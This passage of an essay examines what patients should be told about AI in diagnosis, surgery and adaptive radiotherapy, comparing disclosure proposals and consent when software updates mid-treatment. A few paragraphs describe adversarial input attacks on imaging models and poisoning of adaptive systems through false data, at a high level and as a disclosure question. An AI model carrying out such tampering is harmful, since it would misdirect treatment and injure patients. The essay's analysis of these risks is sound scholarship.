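Rodriguez proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule, which would require doctors to tell patients when AI is more than a background tool and plays a meaningful part in a judgement about diagnosis or treatment. Doctors would not have to explain how the model works, and the rule would not give patients a veto over the AI or a right to care from humans alone. Rodriguez expects professional guidance, hospital policies, device labels and patient decision aids to put the rule into practice, beginning in radiology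 and spreading to fields such as oncology.

The rule's main practical attraction is that doctors could follow it easily. They would only have to tell patients what the AI does, so a hospital could comply even if it didn't know how often the current version of its system makes mistakes. Telling patients about the AI would also prompt them to ask questions, which few now know to do.

The legal argument is weaker than the practical one, because *Canterbury* concerns decisions about treatment. A patient may want to know who read a scan without being ready to refuse treatment because of the answer, and the patient in Rodriguez's example has no treatment to accept or refuse. The woman with cervical cancer does have a decision to make, but if she objected to the software, the rule would not require her hospital to treat her without it.

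It is also unclear when a tool becomes a "meaningful participant". Bioethics Today's *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency* describes a diagnostic model that could either produce a diagnosis from a patient's scans or run in the background, issuing an alert only when its output conflicts with what the clinician has entered. Both uses involve the same model, but only the first clearly meets Rodriguez's test. Hospitals would therefore have to classify each use of a product separately.

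Online adaptive radiotherapy probably falls under the rule, since AI draws the outlines that staff start from. Surgical navigation is harder to classify because registration may involve no machine learning. A surgeon following the rule might have to mention the AI that draws nerve fibres on the scan, but could leave out the risk of a registration error that would put every instrument in the wrong place. A patient worried about computers guiding the operation would want to hear about both.

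### Naming particular risks

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener bases the duty to disclose on risk. Whether a doctor must mention a risk depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, and both have to be considered for the individual patient. A slight paralysis of the hand is worse for a concert pianist than for most people, and a cautious patient may care about odds that others would ignore. After *Montgomery*, a chance of paralysis well below 1% can require disclosure.

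Kiener applies this test to "black box" AI, whose reasoning clinicians cannot follow, and identifies the risks of cyberattacks, systematic bias and a mismatch between the system's assumptions and the patient's circumstances. He argues that doctors must disclose these risks in some cases, so his argument depends on how serious and likely they are in each kind of treatment.

The cyberattack Kiener has in mind is an "input attack". The attacker alters the data that go into the software rather than the software itself, for example by changing a scan too subtly for anyone to see. A model can then label harmless tissue as malignant with more than 99% confidence. Tampering with the images that guide an operation could blind or paralyse the patient. Kiener also thinks it matters that the attacker would wrong the patient as well as harm her.

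One legal objection is that several American courts have held that doctors need to disclose only the risks inherent in a procedure, not the risk that someone will perform it badly. A crime by a stranger seems even further outside the procedure, and doctors have no special knowledge of criminals. Kiener answers that an input attack requires no defect in the software and no lapse by the doctor. Any treatment that relies on such a model is open to attack, so the vulnerability is inherent in the treatment. He also imagines two treatments that are identical except that one uses AI, which adds a medical benefit but exposes the patient to attack. A doctor who described the benefit but left out the danger would give a one-sided account.

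These replies show that the vulnerability is inherent, but not that an attack is likely. As evidence of likelihood, Kiener cites growing attacks on hospitals and a 600% rise in some kinds of cyberattack during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those figures cover computer crime in general, such as breaking into hospital networks. An attack that shuts down a radiotherapy department is a different danger from a falsified scan, and it can interrupt treatment whether or not the department uses AI. Kiener gives no example of an input attack that misdirected a real treatment. Without better evidence, a surgeon who listed input attacks beside nerve damage would make the risk sound far more established than it is.

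The second risk Kiener describes is bias. A model may work badly for people who were underrepresented in its training data, or it may reproduce the prejudices of the clinicians whose decisions it was trained on. One of his examples is a model trained on records in which doctors too readily dismissed heart attacks in older women.

Doctors are not expected to list their own prejudices on a consent form, but Kiener gives two reasons for treating AI differently. First, patients know that people are biased but tend to assume that machines are not, so saying nothing about AI is more likely to mislead them. Second, a patient can hold a doctor to account for harm caused by the doctor's own prejudice. But if the bias is in the model and the doctor has met professional standards, Kiener thinks the harm becomes an inherent risk of the treatment, which the patient accepts by consenting and so should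 at least know about.

That second reason invites the abuse that Spector-Bagdady and London fear, since a hospital that had never checked its model for bias could add a warning and assume it had done enough. Kiener's condition that clinicians meet professional standards prevents this only if those standards include checking the model.

Kiener says AI systems are certain to be biased in some form. He is probably right, but a patient can learn little from this about her chance of being hurt. His examples come from diagnosis and prediction. In radiotherapy, the equivalent would be software that outlines organs less accurately in people whose anatomy was rare in the training data, perhaps because of earlier surgery. Staff might notice this by comparing the outline with the scan, whereas a biased risk prediction usually looks the same as an unbiased one.

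Kiener illustrates mismatch with a model, studied by Caruana and colleagues, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals normally treated them more aggressively. But a doctor who sent such a patient home because of the prediction would take away the treatment that had lowered the risk.

Doctors do not normally warn patients that the research behind their advice may be flawed, and mismatch can be seen as just another risk that an estimate is wrong. Kiener agrees that doctors generally need not give such warnings, but he makes an exception for AI. He wants doctors to tell patients when an estimate is tailored to them, partly because people are too ready to believe that general statistics don't apply to them. He says doctors must then also explain how the tailoring can fail. Kiener adds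 that if AI determined the exact moves in an operation or the exact dose of a drug, mismatch would become an ordinary risk of the procedure.

Adaptive radiotherapy is already close to that situation, and the corrected outlines in Amsterdam and unusable plans in Rochester provide some of the evidence that Kiener admits was sparse. These failures to fit a moving body differ from the hidden correlation in the pneumonia model, and they are errors rather than injuries. Still, they make Kiener's case much stronger for mismatch than for cyberattacks. A radiation oncologist who accepted his test could reasonably leave out input attacks and tell the patient that the software sometimes misjudges their anatomy on the day of treatment and that staff may not catch every mistake.

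### Fitting the disclosure to the tool

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her colleagues Char and Xu proposed a more selective approach in the medical journal *JAMA*. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) quotes their starting point, that doctors do not usually discuss automatic ECG readers or risk calculators with patients, even though these affect treatment. But surveys suggest that many patients would think differently about their care if they knew that AI guided it, which is a reason to consider the use of AI material to consent. The team concentrates on tools that a human oversees, because autonomous AI is still rare in health care. Navigation and online adaptive radiotherapy are both tools of this kind.

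Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides, turns the framework into a choice between asking patients, telling them and doing neither. The choice depends on two things:

- the risk of physical harm, which combines the risk the tool poses, the likelihood that an error will reach the patient, and how severe the harm could be;
- whether the patient has a meaningful opportunity to act on the information, either by opting out or by changing her behaviour to protect her interests.

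Mello recommends that the hospital set a disclosure policy for each tool, so that individual doctors don't have to decide what to say during the consultation and patients at the same hospital get the same information. When the hospital discloses its use of AI, patients should hear what the tool does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is. They should also hear why the hospital believes it improves care, how the hospital monitors its performance, including among subgroups of patients, and whether they can decline it.

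Treatment delivery stands out because an error is more likely to reach the patient. In assessing the risk of tools generally, Mello considers how directly a tool's output leads to the next step and how much time there is to catch a mistake. A radiotherapy plan that staff approve and deliver within minutes is risky by both measures. The physician Kenneth Iserson, quoted by Kusterbeck, expects errors to be more likely when AI performs complex tasks or has learned from small or biased datasets.

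The legal scholar Sara Gerke, interviewed for Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), suggests "proportionate transparency": the more the AI influences a treatment decision, the more the doctor should explain. She thinks current American law requires no disclosure in most cases, with exceptions when the patient asks directly or when the AI's role is material to a surgical or treatment decision. Her ethical proposal bases disclosure on the AI's influence, which is different from its risk. Outlining software influences the dose at every session but might still make the treatment safer, and a feature that surgeons rarely use might cause serious harm the one time it fails.

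In *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues, a group of Swiss-based ethicists and doctors, draw on an analysis of Swiss law and interviews with doctors and AI experts. They conclude that doctors usually need not tell patients about AI that supports a decision. Doctors do need specific consent if the AI makes the decision, or if the hospital sends the patient's data to an outside company.

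In their examples from anaesthesia, a monitor that estimates how deeply a patient is unconscious needs no special consent, but an experimental system that uses such readings to set the dose of anaesthetic does. They also require consent for a model that predicts a heart rhythm disorder from a normal ECG, because the doctor cannot verify the prediction and acting on it may mean putting the patient on blood thinners for life. The test therefore depends on both who makes the final decision and whether the doctor can check the AI's output.

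The rule about data comes from data protection law and doesn't depend on how dangerous the AI is, so it could require permission for a harmless program that sends scans to its maker. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, from a taskforce on colorectal surgery, recommends layered consent, in which patients decide separately about the treatment, the use and sharing of their data, and the development of AI tools. A patient could then accept an AI-assisted operation but refuse to let the recording be used to train a future model.

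In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) draw on interviews with members of hospital patient councils in one US health network to propose three levels of patient involvement. A general written notice would be enough for most tools, which are low-risk. Intermediate tools would need assent, the kind of simple agreement a nurse gets before putting in a drip. High-risk tools would need full informed consent, with a discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives.

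A tool moves up a level if it is less reliable, handles sensitive data or works with little oversight. Stein and colleagues count a tool as high-risk if clinicians are very likely to follow it uncritically, even when they formally approve its output. This addresses a weakness in the Swiss rule, since a clinician's approval is not always evidence that the clinician made the decision. Surgeons looking at gallbladder images, for example, accepted most of the wrong suggestions they saw.

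Stein and colleagues also want the full discussion when turning down an intermediate-risk tool would make treatment more dangerous, because the patient needs to know what she would be giving up. They judge the whole system of care, not just the model, so a hospital with careful checks might need to give only a brief notice about software that another hospital should discuss at length.

### A spinal operation and a course of radiotherapy

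A fictional case written for the *AMA Journal of Ethics* shows how a conversation about surgical AI can go wrong. Mr K, aged 54, has a herniated disc pressing on a nerve. His surgeon, Dr L, recommends operating with a robotic guidance system called Mazor Renaissance. She explains that its AI software will analyse his images and plan where her tools go, and that she has used it in more than 30 similar operations over about a year. Mr K says he doesn't want a robot doing his surgery.

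*How Should Clinicians Communicate With Patients About the Roles of Artificially Intelligent* (Schiff and Borenstein, 2019) advises Dr L to explain in basic terms how the image recognition works and exactly what she and the system will each do. It also recommends that she say what harm a mistake by either could cause, and describe studies comparing the system with surgeons working without it. In the paper's account, Dr L is responsible for the plan and the system guides the placement of her tools, but she had described the software as doing the planning. Mr K may have been frightened partly because her description made the machine sound more independent than it was.

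Seven years later, the SAGES white paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, gives surgeons similar advice but recommends that they disclose more. Surgeons should explain whether the AI is a diagnostic aid, a navigational guide or an active participant in the operation, and how they can check and override it. Depending on the system, they should probably also discuss bias, malfunction and threats to privacy. They should disclose their own training and experience with the system.

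The white paper also tells surgeons to be ready to discuss care without AI, including any data on how the outcome might differ. This may be the most useful advice for Mr K, who has already said he would prefer care without AI. It is also the hardest to follow, because a surgeon using a product cleared without clinical testing may have to say that nobody has measured the difference.

The white paper proposes that certified training in how an AI model fails should matter more than the number of operations a surgeon has done with it, because surgeons cannot inspect the reasoning of many models. If hospitals required such certification, a surgeon who lacked it and did not tell the patient might breach the duty of informed consent even if the operation met the proper standard. That would differ considerably from the usual American rule on inexperience.

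The table applies the main proposals to Mr K and to the woman with cervical cancer. The radiotherapy column is an extrapolation, since these proposals were mostly written about other kinds of AI.

| Proposal | What Dr L would tell Mr K | What the radiation oncologist would tell her patient |
|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez | AI will analyse your images, and a robotic system will guide my tools | At each session, AI will outline your organs, and software will use the outlines to make a new plan |
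| Kiener | The system could misread your anatomy, and a misplaced tool could damage a nerve | The software may misjudge where your organs are that day. If staff miss this, the tumour may get too little radiation or the rectum too much |
| Mello | What the system does, why we use it, how we monitor it, and whether I can operate without it | The same points, and whether you could have conventional radiotherapy |
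| Shaw and colleagues | Nothing specific if I make the decisions and guidance is standard practice, unless your data leave the hospital | Nothing specific if staff really decide on each plan, unless your data leave the hospital |
| Stein and colleagues | The risks, benefits and alternatives, unless the system is reliable enough for simple agreement | The same discussion, unless the hospital can show that the software and its checks are highly reliable |

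The proposals differ less in Mr K's case than the table suggests. He raised the subject himself, so Dr L has to discuss it under any of them. Shaw and colleagues might not require her to bring up the guidance system, but they expect doctors who discuss AI to be ready to answer questions.

The woman with cervical cancer has not asked, so under the Swiss rule her case depends on how much control staff approval gives over her treatment. The software calculates a radiation dose, much as the experimental anaesthesia system sets a drug dose, but staff review the outlines and the plan before the machine delivers it. They can also compare the outlines with the scan, unlike a doctor given a prediction that can't be verified. Nominally, this makes the AI decision support, as Shaw and colleagues use the term. Yet the results from Essen suggest that the software's draft determines more of the treatment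 than the approval step implies.

The answer is clearer under Mello's two questions. A bad plan could cause physical harm, and there is little time to catch it. If the hospital also offers conventional radiotherapy, the patient has a real choice, and someone should ask her which treatment she wants. Even if it does not, she can use the information. If she understands that the software builds each plan on that day's anatomy, she has a better reason to follow the instructions for preparing her bladder and bowel. Problems with this preparation caused most of the aborted sessions in Rochester.

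Her doctor will find less professional help than Dr L would today, because the SAGES advice covers only surgery.

### Overload, alarm and patients without a choice

Doctors often object that patients are already told too much. In the focus groups reported in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence in Real-World Health*, physicians warned that compulsory disclosure could overwhelm patients and add to administrative work. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also get permission for each type of suture, and what they should do if a patient insisted on the wrong one. Shaw and colleagues also think that informing patients about every use of AI would be disproportionate. Patient advocates and ethicists in the focus groups still tended to want patients to be notified, especially when AI helps make a diagnosis or treatment plan.

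The suture comparison is a good argument against telling patients about every piece of software, but it is less persuasive when the software brings a distinct risk and the patient could have the treatment without it. Stein and colleagues also question the broader claim that AI is like any other aid doctors consult. Doctors choose to look something up or call a colleague, whereas AI tools usually give output without being asked and prompt the clinician to act on it. The tools are also harder to explain, and evidence that they help patients is inconsistent.

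Selective disclosure reduces the burden, though each proposal does it differently. Mello would leave out tools that pose little risk and give patients nothing to decide. Stein and colleagues would list routine tools in a general notice, where interested patients can find them. Rodriguez's acknowledgment is short enough to fit into an ordinary conversation. Kiener's approach is the most likely to produce long lists, because someone can always think of another risk, but a doctor can also use his likelihood test to remove items.

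A second worry is that disclosure will frighten patients away from safer treatment. The SAGES white paper notes that patients may get their ideas about AI from the media and science fiction, and may expect an operation without errors or be terrified that the machine will make them. Schiff and Borenstein suggest that the doctor listen to the patient's fears and respond with evidence about the particular procedure, though this depends on such evidence existing. Mello cites arguments that disclosure might create distrust and that candour might build trust. She adds that a lawsuit would reveal the use of AI anyway, and a patient who learns of it then may be much angrier.

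Some patients will refuse a system that would have helped them. Stein and colleagues accept this, because medicine already lets patients refuse treatment even when refusing harms their health. Shaw and colleagues argue that if AI comes to provide better care, hospitals that do not use it may have to tell their patients so. Mr K, who asked for Dr L to "do it all", could then be entitled to hear about the risks of that choice as well as the risks of the robot.

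The hardest objection is that telling patients about AI may seem pointless or even cruel when they have no choice, for example because every radiotherapy machine in the region uses the same software. Under Mello's framework, the lack of choice counts against discussing it with them, though a high enough risk could still justify doing so. Stein and colleagues reply that some people value knowing even when they cannot refuse, and that withholding the information for their own good is paternalistic. Kiener's position partly supports them, since he thinks doctors' duty to warn of harm goes beyond obtaining consent.

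A notice can satisfy a patient's wish to know, but it should not be called consent if she has no acceptable way to refuse. Hospitals can often do more to provide one than they first suppose. Dr L, for example, may be able to refer Mr K to a colleague who operates without the guidance system. If treatment without the AI is unavailable or clearly worse, the doctor can say so, and the patient can decide whether to accept treatment with it.

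## The view that a changing system needs fuller or repeated consent

All of these proposals have the doctor describe the system as it is on the day of the conversation. The hospital may install a new version before treatment begins or partway through it, and another hospital may still use an older one. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, argue that a standard explanation may not be enough for some treatments when systems vary in this way.

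The paper discusses adaptive systems, although regulators had approved only locked ones when it appeared. Sundholm (2025), in *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech*, reported that doctors were still not using adaptive systems to treat patients, largely because approval and liability rules suited them badly. Under the FDA's traditional approach, every change to an adaptive system triggers another review, which gives makers a reason to lock their products. Much of the argument is therefore about future products, but some of it applies to the locked products that hospitals already use, because these change with each new version.

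### Hatherley and Sparrow's argument

Hatherley and Sparrow concede that adaptive decision support is unlikely to affect consent, because nobody usually expects doctors to tell patients which technologies informed a recommendation. They think treatment delivery is different, and give robotic surgery and "hypothetically, AI guided radiation therapy" as examples. When a system helps deliver treatment, its nature may well be relevant to consent, because continued learning adds risks that patients may need to know about.

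One of these is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model learning from new data overwrites what it learned earlier and its performance suddenly drops. For example, outlining software that learned for several months almost entirely from men with prostate cancer might become much worse at finding the uterus. The other risk is bias that develops after the system enters use. If staff at one hospital habitually drew the rectum too small in heavier patients, and the software learned from their corrections, it would start to make the same mistake.

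When discussing the quality of care, Hatherley and Sparrow describe a version of the cyberattack that worries Kiener. An attacker who feeds false data to an adaptive system could change how it treats every later patient, whereas tampering with the input to a locked system can corrupt only individual outputs. They give no example of this happening in practice, so the case for including it in a consent discussion is as weak as it is for Kiener's input attacks.

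Hatherley and Sparrow write that giving patients general or "standard" information about such treatments "may not be sufficient to secure informed consent to treatment". They give two examples. One patient returns to a clinic after some time and receives treatment that differs, perhaps significantly, from what she had before. Another moves to a hospital with its own copy of the same system, where both the risks and their level may differ. Fully informed consent may therefore require the doctor to explain the risks of the particular system that will treat the patient. But Hatherley and Sparrow warn that manufacturers may not always be able to supply this information, because the systems change, differ between sites and have inner workings that are hard to understand.

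They hedge almost every step with "may", and they do not claim that standard information is always inadequate or that every update needs a new signature. They also don't say what a doctor should do when nobody knows the risks of the version in use. The more plausible reading is that doctors should tell patients what is known about the particular system and admit what is not. A strict reading would mean that patients could not validly consent to such a treatment at all, which would be hard to accept, since patients regularly consent to new operations whose risks surgeons know only roughly.

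The argument is somewhat weaker for a locked system. Retraining a model for a new version can also make it worse at something it used to do well, but the maker can test the new version before releasing it. With an adaptive system, the loss may go unnoticed until a patient is treated badly. Locked copies also don't become different by learning from different patients, although hospitals still differ in their scanners, staff and installed versions.

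Hatherley and Sparrow accept that clinicians already cope with equipment that varies between hospitals and tools that change during their careers, but they argue that adaptive systems may change too fast for clinicians to keep up. This argument is less convincing for a locked system that changes only occasionally, as long as someone tells clinicians about each change.

### A dose plan that a doctor approves

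This argument depends heavily on the distinction between decision support and treatment delivery, but some products are hard to classify. Suppose that software writes a complete dose plan for a man with bladder cancer. A radiation oncologist studies and approves it the next morning, and treatment starts a week later. The software looks like decision support because the doctor had plenty of time to reject the plan. But the plan directly shapes the man's treatment, and the patient never gets to discuss it.

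Hatherley and Sparrow exempt decision support because, by custom, doctors need not list the technologies behind a recommendation. That custom does not cover a dose plan, which is not a recommendation to the patient, since he had already agreed to radiotherapy when the software produced the plan. If the same software advised 20 sessions instead of 30, the doctor would put that advice to the patient, who could refuse it. The same product can therefore support a decision or help to deliver treatment, depending on the output.

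The doctor's day of review still matters because a plan examined at leisure is probably safer than one approved in a few minutes with the patient on the table, and the doctor may have less to explain about it.

The exemption for decision support is also less clear-cut than it seems. Elsewhere in the paper, Hatherley and Sparrow argue that a changing support system could make it harder for doctors and patients to decide together. A system might favour surgery for a certain kind of patient in March and radiotherapy in May. A patient who asks what changed may get no useful answer, even if her doctor is right to rely on the system because it is more accurate than the alternatives. If she then agrees to the treatment without understanding why her doctor prefers it, her consent is poorer, whether or not the doctor had a duty to mention the software. Hatherley's later rejection of the disclosure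 thesis is easiest to reconcile with this paper if it is read as a claim about decision support.

### Whether a general warning is enough

A hospital could try to address all this with one line on the consent form, such as "The maker updates this software, and its performance varies." Defenders of this approach can point out that patients already accept a lot of unmeasured uncertainty. Patients don't know how well their surgeon slept or how the surgeon compares with others at the hospital. They take newly approved drugs whose rarest side effects have not yet appeared. The complication rates their doctors quote often come from studies at other hospitals. If consent is valid despite these gaps, there seems to be little reason to hold software to a stricter standard.

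*Artificial Intelligence in Biomedicine* supports this position in a discussion of European principles on consent. According to that discussion, there is no reason to exclude even self-learning systems from the ordinary rules, provided the patient has accepted the AI's involvement and the doctor keeps direct control of the final decision. The doctor has to know the potential benefits and risks, but not the technical details. A general warning also does not go out of date, whereas a risk figure for this month's version may be wrong by next month.

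The main objection is that such a warning does not help anyone choose. Suppose the woman with cervical cancer could go to either of two hospitals that use the same product. One has run its current version for a year, with a physicist in the room at every session. The other installed a new version last week and keeps its physicist on call. Both give her the same accurate warning. It gives her no reason to prefer either hospital, and doesn't help her judge whether she would do better with conventional radiotherapy and a wider margin.

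Another problem is that the sentence stays true however the system changes. If an update doubled the number of bad outlines, the hospital would not have to change the wording. The warning therefore cannot show when patients need new information.

The comparison with other uncertainties also works only where the doctor knows no more than the patient. Nobody can tell a patient how well her surgeon will perform on the day, but a hospital knows which version of the software it runs, when it installed it, what the maker said had changed, what its own staff check, and whether it can offer treatment without the software. It may also know that staff have had to redraw more outlines since the last update. Hospitals may struggle to turn such facts into a reliable risk figure, but a doctor can still mention the ones that bear on the patient's choice. A general warning is enough only when the hospital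 has nothing more specific to say that could affect the decision, which is probably true of many minor updates.

Makers could also try to make general information more accurate by keeping the copies from becoming different from one another. In federated learning, copies at many hospitals train a shared model while each hospital keeps its own patients' records. All the copies can then change together, so one description of the model would fit them all. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that a model built for everyone may perform worse for some groups than one tuned to the patients of a single hospital. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) adds that biases that develop after deployment may go unnoticed in such a system until they have harmed patients. With a shared model, doctors could give patients general information that is more accurate overall but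 more misleading for those the model serves badly.

### Thirty sessions and one update

The two patients whom Hatherley and Sparrow describe are fairly easy cases. Someone who returns for new treatment or goes to another hospital will normally have a new consent discussion anyway, and the doctor can describe the current system then. An update in the middle of a course of treatment is a harder case.

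Suppose the man with bladder cancer has 30 sessions of online adaptive radiotherapy, five a week, and signs a consent form before they begin. After session 12, the hospital installs a new version of the outlining software. He has 18 sessions left, or 60% of his treatment.

Under the bundling argument, his consent already covers the new version. That seems right if the update leaves the risks of his treatment roughly unchanged. Suppose he accepted a 5% chance of lasting bowel damage, and a full course with the new version would carry a 6% chance. If every session contributed equally, updating after 12 of his 30 sessions would make his risk 12/30 × 5% + 18/30 × 6% = 5.6%. If the update had come after session 28, his risk would have been just under 5.1%. These percentages are invented, and bowel damage does not build up so evenly, but the example shows why the same update can matter to a patient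 at the start of treatment and hardly matter to one near the end.

His options have also changed. Before session 1, he could have chosen to have his bladder removed instead. If he stops after session 12, he will have had some of the side effects but too little radiation to control the tumour. His realistic choices are to continue with the new version or, if the hospital can arrange it, to finish with the old one or with conventional radiotherapy.

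The hospital could handle the update in four ways.

| Approach | What happens to this patient | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advance consent | Before session 1, he agrees to any version within stated limits | Wide limits tell him little, and the hospital may be unable to check narrow ones |
| Notice | Before session 13, staff tell him what has changed and whom he can ask | A few minutes of staff time, and perhaps worry he can do nothing about |
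| Re-consent | His doctor discusses the remaining 18 sessions with him, and he agrees again or finishes another way | Doctors' time, possible delay, and pressure to agree halfway through |
| One version throughout | The hospital finishes his course on the old version | Two versions running side by side, and he misses any improvement |

Advance consent resembles a predetermined change control plan, in which a regulator authorises a list of future changes along with the device. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) gives a reason for hospitals not to use that list as the limit of the patient's consent too. Under the European Union's AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning do not trigger a new assessment if the maker planned and documented them at the first one, yet these changes can still alter how far users should rely on the output. The limits of a patient's consent would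 have to concern things he cares about. For example, he could agree that the hospital need not ask him again as long as the update adds no new kind of harm, makes none of the listed harms clearly more likely, and leaves staff checking every outline.

Re-consent best respects his choice when he has a real one, but the burdens add up quickly. If 40 patients are in the middle of treatment on the day of an update and each discussion takes 20 minutes, doctors need more than 13 hours for the discussions. Delay can also be dangerous, because some tumours can regrow during a gap in radiotherapy. If the hospital asked for consent again at every minor release, patients would probably sign without listening. And someone with 18 sessions left, who depends on the same staff every day, is not well placed to refuse.

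Keeping each patient on one version would require the hospital to run two versions at once after an update, because new patients start all the time and some are always partway through a course. With six-week courses, the old version would have to stay in use for about six weeks after the switch. The maker would have to support both versions, and staff could load the wrong one, the kind of human error that Balaji and colleagues found so often in their lists of possible failures. It would also be wrong to keep a patient on a version with a dangerous fault that the update repairs. Ferrario and Hatherley reject a complete halt to updates because a system that never changes becomes less suited to changing conditions. A six-week delay is a much smaller problem. Keeping patients on one version also protects them less than it seems to, since the hospital can still replace a scanner or change its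 staff halfway through their treatment.

In surgery, the software may change after the patient consents. A woman who consents in March to a navigated operation in June may have it with software that the hospital installed in May. Her surgeon will normally see her again before the operation and can easily tell her then. The hospital should preferably mention the change at a visit before the day of surgery, because that morning is a poor time to bring up a new risk.

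Calls for continuing consent in medical AI often concern patients' data, where the problem is somewhat different. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* proposes continuous disclosure, so that people can revise their consent as companies find new uses for their records. *Ethical Challenges and Evolving Strategies in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks whether doctors should revisit consent frequently when models keep updating on patients' data, and notes that a model may already have learned from a patient's data by the time she opts out. The man with bladder cancer cannot take back his first 12 sessions either, but his decision still determines what happens to his body in the next 18, so it is more urgent that he hear about a serious change in time.

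### When an update is material

The hospital needs a way to tell which updates deserve more than a line of notice. The legal test of materiality adapts fairly well if one applies it to the decision the patient still has to make. Would a reasonable person with 18 sessions left, and only these alternatives, probably weigh the update in deciding how to go on? A workable rule would ask for re-consent when an update meets both of these conditions:

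- it adds a new kind of harm, makes a known harm clearly more likely or more severe, or removes a check that protected the patient;
- the patient can still do something about it, such as finishing with another version, switching to conventional treatment or waiting.

"Clearly" has to stay a matter of judgement, as materiality did in *Montgomery*. If the patient told his doctor at the start that the software worried him, the doctor should tell him even about an update that most people would ignore. If the change is serious but he has no alternative, he should get an honest notice that doesn't present the change as a choice.

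Improvements rarely meet the first condition, though they can matter before treatment begins. A patient with a slow-growing tumour might choose to wait three weeks for a much better version. An update can also reveal a fault in the version it replaces. If the maker announces that it has corrected a tendency to misdraw the bowel, the hospital should review the 12 sessions it has already delivered. If those sessions may have harmed the patient, the doctor owes him an explanation, even if he has no decisions left to make.

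Updates are hardest to judge when the staff themselves do not understand them. Update opacity occurs when expert users cannot explain why a new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley describe three possible causes: nobody kept the relevant records, the information is buried in documents that clinicians have no time to read, or it is too technical to use. This matters in practice because clinicians learn from experience where a system tends to go wrong, and an update can make that experience misleading.

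Suppose the old version often drew the rectum too small, and staff had learned to look there first. The new version may be more accurate on average, and it draws the rectum well, but it sometimes misses a loop of bowel. If nobody tells the staff, they will keep checking the rectum first, and more of the bowel errors may reach patients. The risk of the update therefore depends partly on what the hospital tells its staff.

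Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose to users. They would measure a system on several dimensions, such as accuracy and the effectiveness of human oversight, and sort the results into a few levels. In their simplified example, accuracy alone sets the level, with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9. A drop from 0.97 to 0.91 would leave the system in its top level and trigger no reassessment. Clinicians might still need to hear about it, so the framework has a separate threshold for disclosing changes within a level. They reject disclosing every change, because users would stop paying attention, or disclosing none, because that undermines justified reliance. They do not offer one set of thresholds for every product, and they write about users of AI systems, not specifically about patients giving consent.

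A hospital should therefore tell its staff about many updates that it need not mention to patients. For example, an update that moves errors from one organ to another may leave a patient's overall risk unchanged once staff know where to look. But if the hospital cannot tell its staff what has changed, it should treat the update as potentially material to consent until it has run its own checks. Makers can help by publishing a new report with each version. They can also limit updates so that the system behaves as before where clinicians depend on it, although that may mean giving up some improvement.

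American regulations on research with human participants require researchers, where appropriate, to promise in the consent form to pass on "significant new findings" that may affect a person's willingness to continue. This rule suits a 30-session course of treatment because it concerns the decision to continue and does not require new consent for every small amendment. It would need some changes for use in ordinary care. Clinical trials often have a committee that watches the results, while a radiotherapy department may have nobody with that job. A new version also arrives without any findings from the hospital's own patients, and if the hospital waited for them, it would act too late for those treated in the first weeks. It would have to act on what it knew beforehand, such as the maker's description of the change and the results of its own tests. It should also act on worrying results about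 the current version, even if no update is planned.

### Whether patients are research subjects

Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024), in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified*, argue that there is a strong prima facie case, one that holds unless rebutted, for treating continuous learning by adaptive systems as medical research. Patients whose care involves these systems would then be research subjects.

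Sparrow and colleagues start from the Belmont Report, a founding American statement of research ethics. It defines clinical practice as interventions designed solely to improve the wellbeing of an individual patient, and research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalisable knowledge. Sparrow and colleagues accept an earlier argument by McCradden and colleagues that training a medical model on patients' data is research. They argue that learning after release is essentially the same process, so it must be research too. In most cases a patient would benefit just as much from a copy of the model that did not learn from her data, so the learning is for the sake of other people.

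One could object that a model does not test any hypothesis a person could write down. Sparrow and colleagues admit that the hypotheses can be hard to identify, but reply that people already treat these models as containing knowledge about the world, for instance when they demand an explanation for a system's output.

Sparrow and colleagues also worry about the relationship that continuous learning creates between patients and manufacturers. A company's product improves as more people use it, so the company has a reason to encourage use that is not clinically needed, especially in patients with rare conditions, whose data are valuable. It might also exclude patients who would benefit but whose data would not improve the system. Doctors might order extra tests or visits to supply data, though Sparrow and colleagues concede that this last concern is somewhat speculative. They do not think their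 case depends on risk alone, because a clinician should put the patient's interests first, whereas a researcher may legitimately seek new findings.

They make an exception for devices that learn only from one patient and only for that patient's benefit, such as an implant that gets better at predicting its owner's seizures. The exception no longer applies if the maker uses the results to improve other people's devices. It would cover radiotherapy software that learned over 30 sessions how one man's bladder fills and then deleted what it had learned. Current online adaptive radiotherapy does not need the exception, because its software is locked.

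Supporters of adaptive systems might prefer a gentler label, such as the learning healthcare system, in which hospitals routinely gather knowledge as part of care, or quality improvement, which aims at immediate gains in a particular setting. Sparrow and colleagues find quality improvement more plausible when a system learns from one hospital's patients to improve care there, but they still resist the label because of the risk and the changed relationships. They also reject a comparison with surgical innovation, because a surgeon who tries a new technique hopes it will help that patient, while most patients get no clear benefit from a system that learns from them rather than a locked one.

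The argument is most persuasive about the use of patients' data, but it does less to settle what patients should be told about the treatment itself. A patient treated with an adaptive system contributes data to it and is also exposed to the effects of what it has learned from earlier patients. She would still be exposed to those effects if she refused to let it learn from her. Calling her a research subject gives her no information about how well the current version works.

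The argument may also apply beyond adaptive systems. If training a model on patients' data is research, a maker that collects data from a locked product to train its next version is also doing research. This seems to follow from what Sparrow and colleagues accept about initial training. The practical consequences could be modest because, as they note, American privacy law permits research on de-identified records without each patient's authorisation.

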